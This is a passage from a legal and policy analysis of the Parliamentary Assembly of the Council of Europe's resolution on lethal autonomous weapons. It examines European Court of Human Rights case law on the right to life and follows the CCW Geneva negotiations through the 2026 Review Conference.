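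Even if the Court accepted the reply, it would still examine the planning, including whether anyone had closed the road or checked how common the model was, and why the munition needed forty minutes and had no video link. On these facts the state would probably lose on the planning alone, without any argument about honest belief. If police had closed the road and the driver had broken through a barrier during a five-minute search, the state would have a respectable defence even though nobody was watching. Cottier's conclusion is therefore convincing for long, unsupervised searches but too broad if it also covers short, tightly confined ones.

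A video link would not ensure compliance either. An operator with eight seconds to decide and a label on the screen identifying the lorry as the target might well form an honest belief. But if the software had presented a weak match as a definite one, the operator would be in the same position as the soldiers in Gibraltar, and the fault would again lie with those who organised the operation.

### Mines on the East German border

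About two and a half million people fled East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. To stop others from leaving, the government built the Berlin Wall and equipped the border with anti-personnel mines and automatic-fire systems, fragmentation mines mounted on the fence and triggered by trip-wires. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths, and one group of researchers counted 938. After reunification, German courts convicted three former leaders, Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz, of intentional homicide. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had not been crimes at the time.

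*Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) was about Article 7 of the European Convention, which forbids punishment for acts that were not criminal at the time. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation by Germany. The Council of Europe presents the judgment as a landmark under the heading *No punishment without law*. East Germany could not have been a defendant, since it had never joined the Convention and no longer existed.

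Cottier's report does not mention Article 7. It correctly records the Court's view that the mines and automatic-fire systems "flagrantly infringed" constitutional rights, but does not explain that the constitution was East Germany's. According to the English text of PACE's verbatim record, his speech wrongly described these as rights "guaranteed by the Convention". The judgment does discuss the right to life. When the former leaders invoked the exceptions in Article 2, the Court answered that the deaths were in no sense the result of "absolutely necessary" force. It added that the border regime had disregarded the right to life in international human rights treaties. These passages support the ruling on Article 7, but they are not a finding that anyone had breached Article 2.

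Following Musco Eklund, Cottier took the case to show that someone must assess necessity each time a system is used. This inference is a bigger problem than the label, because human border guards also killed people. East Germany stopped using mines and automatic-fire systems in about 1984, and guards shot dead twenty-year-old Chris Gueffroy in February 1989. The Court condemned the orders to the guards along with the devices. The killings were unlawful because the state was prepared to kill unarmed people for trying to leave, and a human decision before each device went off would not have made them lawful.

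Musco Eklund also discussed two mine cases that the Court did decide under Article 2, and Cottier used neither. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), the army had laid mines around a military site, put up two rows of barbed wire and warning signs, and informed the villagers. The Court found this insufficient because villagers grazed animals on the land and children could still get in. In *Albekov and Others v. Russia* (2008), Russia denied having laid the mines. The Court saw no need to decide who had, because the authorities knew about the mines and had failed to clear or seal off the area or to warn residents properly.

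These are better precedents for LAWS. They suggest that a state using a weapon that strikes without a further human decision must keep civilians out of the weapon's reach, and that a warning may not be enough. Under *Albekov*, a government might even have to protect its population from stray autonomous munitions launched by others.

### Proportionality and the duty to investigate

Paragraph 39 of Cottier's report mixes two proportionality tests. Article 2 requires force to be strictly proportionate to one of the three permitted purposes. The IHL test weighs civilian harm against military advantage and does not count the lives of the soldiers under attack. Cottier's example of the balance is "the value of life and military advantage". Musco Eklund had used the same pair as an example after stating the Article 2 test correctly, and Cottier kept the example but left out the test.

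If security forces kill an armed suspect in an empty field when they could have arrested him, they don't violate the IHL rule on proportionality, because no civilian is at risk. But they do violate Article 2, which also protects the suspect's life.

Cottier added that states which pioneer new technology have a special responsibility to strike the right balance. This principle comes from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about the retention of DNA information. The report notes in a footnote that the case concerned private life, not the right to life, but Cottier left this out of his speech. The principle may well extend to weapons, since more is at stake when a state experiments with lethal force than with a database. But the Court has not said so, and it developed the principle under the looser test of what is necessary in a democratic society.

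Both the resolution's sub-paragraph on Article 2 and the report's human rights section omit a more useful part of the case law, which is the duty Article 2 places on states to investigate killings effectively. According to Musco Eklund, an investigation must be able to establish the facts, decide whether the force was justified and identify those responsible. When only the authorities know what happened, the burden may fall on them to provide a convincing explanation. In the Beslan case, the European Court of Human Rights found the Russian investigation ineffective because it could not determine whether the force had been justified.

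The duty to investigate under Article 2 would probably require a state using an autonomous weapon to keep the sensor images, the target profile, the settings at launch and any commands from the operator. A state that could not reconstruct why its weapon selected a target might breach Article 2 on that ground alone, even if the strike itself was lawful. Paragraph 10 of the resolution deals with responsibility but does not mention this existing duty.

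### Attacks abroad and lawful acts of war

States owe the rights in the European Convention to everyone within their jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is rarely in doubt on a state's own territory. Abroad, according to Musco Eklund's summary, a state has jurisdiction only if it has effective control over an area or its agents have authority and control over a person. Neither condition clearly covers a munition that crosses a front line, because the state that launches it may not control the ground or the people on it.

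Cottier's human rights analysis does not address whether Article 2 covers cross-border attacks during active fighting. The Court had already ruled on this in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021). It held that Russia had no jurisdiction over the fighting during the five-day war of August 2008, because the armies were contesting control in a "context of chaos", though Russia still had to investigate the deaths. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the leading judgment therefore largely excluded such attacks from the substantive protection of Article 2.

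The law has since moved towards the Assembly's position. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the Court found that people affected by Russia's military attacks in Ukraine came within Russia's jurisdiction, including during active hostilities. It stressed how extensive and carefully planned the attacks were. It is unclear whether a single strike abroad by an autonomous weapon would be enough to establish jurisdiction.

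Cottier also did not discuss Article 15, which lets states suspend some of their obligations in time of war. For the right to life, it permits this only for deaths resulting from "lawful acts of war". After such a derogation, a killing that complies with IHL does not breach Article 2. The United Kingdom had made no derogation in *Hassan*, and the Court took IHL into account anyway, so a state fighting an international war may not need one. In either case, whether a battlefield strike is lawful depends mainly on distinction, proportionality and precautions. In war, Article 2 mostly adds duties to legislate, plan and investigate, and the Assembly mentioned only the duty to legislate in paragraph 6.4.

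### Police use

Article 2 applies in full outside armed conflict. Cottier left that situation for a separate report, which the Assembly did not request in the resolution. But the case law he used would be far more directly relevant in peacetime than in war.

*Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), which Musco Eklund cited in a footnote, shows how demanding the test would be. Soldiers shot a Greek Cypriot in the buffer zone that divides Cyprus. The Court held that they could not open fire automatically on people who merely seemed suspicious, and first had to assess whether there was an imminent risk of death or serious harm. An automated gun that fired at anyone who entered a border strip would fail that test. A police robot might pass if an officer made the assessment and gave the order to fire, but then it would not be a LAWS.

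## The Geneva talks and the proposed treaty

In paragraphs 11 to 18 of the resolution, the Assembly chose the CCW as the place to negotiate rules on LAWS, backed a proposal that several European governments had already made there, and suggested an alternative in case the talks failed.

### Where the talks stood in January 2023

Governments had been discussing LAWS in Geneva for almost nine years and had agreed on little beyond what existing law already required. Their best-known joint text was a 2019 list of eleven guiding principles. One of these, that humans cannot transfer accountability for a weapon to a machine, reappears in paragraph 13 of the resolution. The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years. At the sixth, in December 2021, they gave the GGE ten more days of meetings to work out "possible measures" by consensus.

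Delegations discussed incompatible proposals. The options in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) include binding instruments, a non-binding one, a clarification of existing duties, a mix of prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, and no new legal measures. The group did not choose between them and recommended that its work continue.

In paragraph 12, the Assembly overstated the progress made at the July 2022 session. It credited the session with an agreement that IHL applies to LAWS and that the right to choose means of warfare is not unlimited. But the group had only "recalled" the second point, which is an old rule, and Cottier's report for PACE shows that the parties had already reaffirmed the first in December 2021. SIPRI saw a more useful development in the 2022 talks, where most states could now agree that the rules needed further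 work and that a two-tier approach was one possible way to do it.

### Two tiers and two thresholds

The Assembly took its version of that approach from the *Working paper* (2022) by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The GGE's list of documents also includes Italy among the sponsors. All eight states are members of the Council of Europe.

In the first tier, CCW parties would recognise that international law already prohibits weapons that cannot comply with it, including LAWS that operate wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would promise not to develop, acquire or use such weapons. In the second tier, they would agree on rules for other weapons with autonomous features.

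The sponsors worked out the second tier in some detail. Commanders and operators would need to understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. Armed forces would limit each mission in space and time, and a person would approve any substantial change to it. The weapon would also have a communication link and a way to deactivate it, "unless technically not feasible". An army that expects the enemy to jam its radio links might invoke that exception for most of its munitions. The Assembly reduced all this to three general clauses in paragraph 13.2, which omit both the link and the exception.

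The first tier has a different problem, which is that it covers far fewer weapons than the committee condemned. In the summary of Cottier's report, the committee condemned weapons that select and kill targets without "any meaningful human control". Paragraph 13.1 covers only LAWS "completely outside any human control". Suppose an operator presses a button whenever a light comes on. Cottier's report, following Horowitz and Scharre, treats this control as not meaningful, so the weapon is among those the committee condemned. Paragraph 13.1 does not cover it, however, because a person is exercising some control within a chain of command. A loitering munition that a commander launches over a wide area is excluded for the same reason. Paragraph 13.1 may therefore cover no weapon an army would want, since it is hard to think of one that nobody would order into action.

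Members described the ban in both broader and narrower terms during the debate, according to the verbatim record (PACE, 2023). Cottier, Gattolin and the Icelandic member Bjarni Jónsson all spoke of weapons without "meaningful" control, while the French member Claude Kern quoted the narrower wording of paragraph 13.1. Cottier later said, while opposing Amendment 5, that the Assembly would declare weapons with "no human control at all" prohibited.

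The opening words of paragraph 13.1 cover any LAWS that cannot be used in conformity with international law, which might include a weapon with wholly unpredictable effects. But each state would still decide for itself which weapons those are. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 8*, Ireland made a similar objection in July 2022. It thought that prohibiting systems "beyond the pale" was a useful start, but that the GGE should not imply this was enough.

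Some lawyers argue that existing law already requires meaningful human control. Cottier thought a treaty should make this requirement explicit and define it clearly and realistically, in the spirit of Article 7 of the European Convention, which prohibits retroactive punishment. The Assembly did not supply a definition.

### Ban or regulate

The four experts at the hearing of 5 November 2021 had many objections to LAWS, but most doubted that a ban would work. Raja Chatila warned that the weapons could not adapt to unforeseen circumstances and that people would trust their data too much. He also said that most states had never entertained a ban because the military advantage was so great. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia found more arguments against developing LAWS than for it, but he expected a ban to be merely declaratory, with companies continuing development in secret. Noel Sharkey, the most critical,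 argued that no autonomous weapon then available or likely soon could fully guarantee compliance with the laws of war, and that oppressive regimes could use LAWS to violate human rights with impunity.

In the Assembly, Pierre-Alain Fridez used military history to argue for a ban. Armies have kept finding ways to kill from further away at less risk to their own soldiers, and he saw LAWS as the next step, with nobody in final control. He expected most future wars to take place in cities, where mistakes would kill civilians, and feared that trivialising the use of LAWS would make them commonplace. Christophe Lacroix cited the bans on anti-personnel mines, cluster bombs and certain chemical weapons. He wanted a definition that would let states prohibit systems that select and attack a human target without human intervention. His proposal is close to the ICRC's position and much wider than paragraph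 13.1.

Cottier and Vladimir Vardanyan answered that nobody could stop the technology. Vardanyan would rather regulate it from the start than face unregulated weapons later. Cottier added that a ban would bind only states that already intended to respect the law, while "the usual suspects" would develop LAWS as they liked.

In 1995 the CCW parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Blinding lasers were probably an easier case than autonomous weapons, since armies had less to gain from them.

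Cottier's point about unwilling states also counts against the regulation he preferred, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. He needed some reason to think that Russia and the United States would sign binding limits if they would not sign a ban, but according to his own report, both refused any legal regulation. (Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer had called Russia "obstructionist" and the United States more constructive.) The argument from realism therefore supports a voluntary code much more strongly than a treaty.

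Olena Khomenko argued that Russia would not stop inventing weapons, so Ukraine would use any solution it judged lawful and militarily useful. She doubted that one formula could cover all future weapons and wanted to confine them to narrow, carefully chosen contexts. She also offered Ukraine's help with a code of conduct. Hers is the hardest case for supporters of a ban, because a state under attack has the least reason to give up a weapon that its enemy keeps. But she left Ukraine to judge for itself what is lawful, and other states at war will make the same claim with less care.

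### The treaty and the code of conduct

The Assembly tried to satisfy both camps by proposing a non-binding code of conduct first and a binding treaty later. Under paragraph 15, the goal is a treaty, either a protocol to the CCW or a separate convention. Under paragraph 16, states should prepare the code while there is no broad consensus for the treaty. The code could set out the guiding principles that states already accept and good practices from individual countries, and states could update it regularly.

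In Geneva in 2022, six states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, submitted a paper on principles and good practices, while eleven states from Latin America, Africa and Asia submitted a draft protocol. France backed the American-led proposal and thought that states could adopt a code of conduct that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3* (2022). The Philippines, one of the states seeking a protocol, replied that there was no consensus on the American approach.

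Petra Bayr, an Austrian socialist, thought the code would do harm. She compared it with the UN and OECD guidelines on companies' supply chains. She said that slavery and child labour persist after decades of such guidelines, and that people use the guidelines as an excuse for not passing laws. Cottier saw the code as a guide for the people who would later negotiate the treaty.

Four of the five amendments concerned this part of the text. Amendment 2 deleted "long-term" from the treaty goal in paragraph 15. Its sponsors explained in PACE's compendium that negotiations had already been going on for a long time. The deletion made the goal sound more urgent, but under paragraph 16 the treaty still has to wait for broad consensus.

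Amendments 1, 3 and 4 were rejected. Two of them would have removed the code of conduct from paragraphs 16 and 18, on the ground that an intermediate step could slow or stall the negotiations. The other would have encouraged member states to devise national rules with a view to an international ban. Lacroix had asked for national legislation in the debate, and said that the Belgian federal parliament would be able to adopt a bill to ban, regulate and control such weapons in a few weeks.

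### From 2023 to the agreed elements of 2026

Ten months after the Assembly's vote, the CCW parties again extended the GGE's work, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said it now had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. That wording let states that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as states that did not.

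In den Bosch put forward a draft in 2024, and delegations revised it over the next two years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally described LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Delegations had accepted this description on the condition that no part of the text was final until they had agreed on all of it.

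The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, its main elements are that states should operate LAWS under responsible human command and control, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. The description of LAWS excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing.

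The elements therefore contain much of the second tier that the Assembly supported, but little of the first. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. Austria told the other parties that "a few delegations" had introduced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

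Governments also disagreed about what they had accepted. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

The resemblance to paragraph 13.2 is not evidence that governments followed the Assembly, because the European sponsors had put the same ideas to the GGE six months before the Assembly endorsed them. Gattolin had hoped that the resolution would influence the negotiations, but Russia, the United Kingdom, Austria and China did not mention it when they commented on the elements in September 2026.

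### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a text there. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In resolution 80/57, from 2025, it called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge them to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

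The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed Russia. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The United States came to the Geneva talks wanting a non-binding document, which states could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification, and proposed a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of them. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that a clear majority of the existing treaty's 128 parties supported binding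 rules.

The majority did not get what it wanted. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties told the GGE to draft an instrument, again without prejudging its nature, and gave it ten days of meetings a year. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". In 2028 the group must report back and recommend, by consensus, what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

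Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported the first reactions. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing. There was some progress, since the GGE previously had only to collect elements and must now write the document itself, but the parties postponed the question that had divided them since the talks began.

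These events only partly support Bayr's warning. The treaty stalled even though there was no code of conduct, so a code cannot have been the main obstacle. But the United States now offers a voluntary document in place of a treaty, which is the substitution she warned about.

### Has the condition for the fallback been met?

In paragraph 18, the Assembly invited states to consider starting work at the Council of Europe if no consensus emerges "within a reasonable period of time" for drafting a code of conduct and then negotiating a treaty, or if these steps appear to have no chance of success. Cottier recommended this alternative because he feared the consensus rule might block the CCW. He had in mind a legal framework that countries outside the Council of Europe could also join.

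Nearly four years after the resolution, there is neither a code of conduct nor a treaty negotiation, and a binding protocol looks unlikely while the United States and Russia oppose one. On a strict reading, the condition in paragraph 18 is not yet met, because states may still agree on a code. The parties have just agreed to draft an instrument that could become one, and the United States wants a text of that kind. The GGE's report in 2028 will be a better test, though a government that wanted to act now could reasonably say that it had waited long enough. The reading would be different if the Assembly had accepted the amendment that removed the code from paragraph 18. The only question would then have been whether states could agree to prepare and negotiate a treaty, and in November 2026 they could not agree to start negotiating one.

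The Assembly only invited states to "consider" the move, so no government has to prove that the Geneva talks have failed. Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute is a more serious obstacle because it excludes matters relating to national defence from the organisation's scope. Neither the resolution nor Cottier's report mentions this exclusion. The governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on artificial intelligence put the same exclusion in Article 3.

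Article 1(d) has not kept the European Court of Human Rights from judging military operations, or the Assembly from debating weapons. But the Court applies a treaty that states have already accepted, and the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, so drafting a new treaty on weapons would be harder to justify under that article. Governments could plausibly present rules on planning operations and investigating deaths as protection of the right to life, but a ban on acquiring a class of weapon concerns national defence much more directly.

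Russia has been outside the Council of Europe since March 2022, so it could not block a treaty there, but the treaty would not bind it either. The Assembly's invitation includes the United States as an observer state. States that want to avoid both the consensus rule and Article 1(d) could negotiate outside both organisations, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but this too would risk leaving out the main military powers.

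A treaty on police and border forces would fit the Council of Europe better, since the defence exclusion would not stand in its way.
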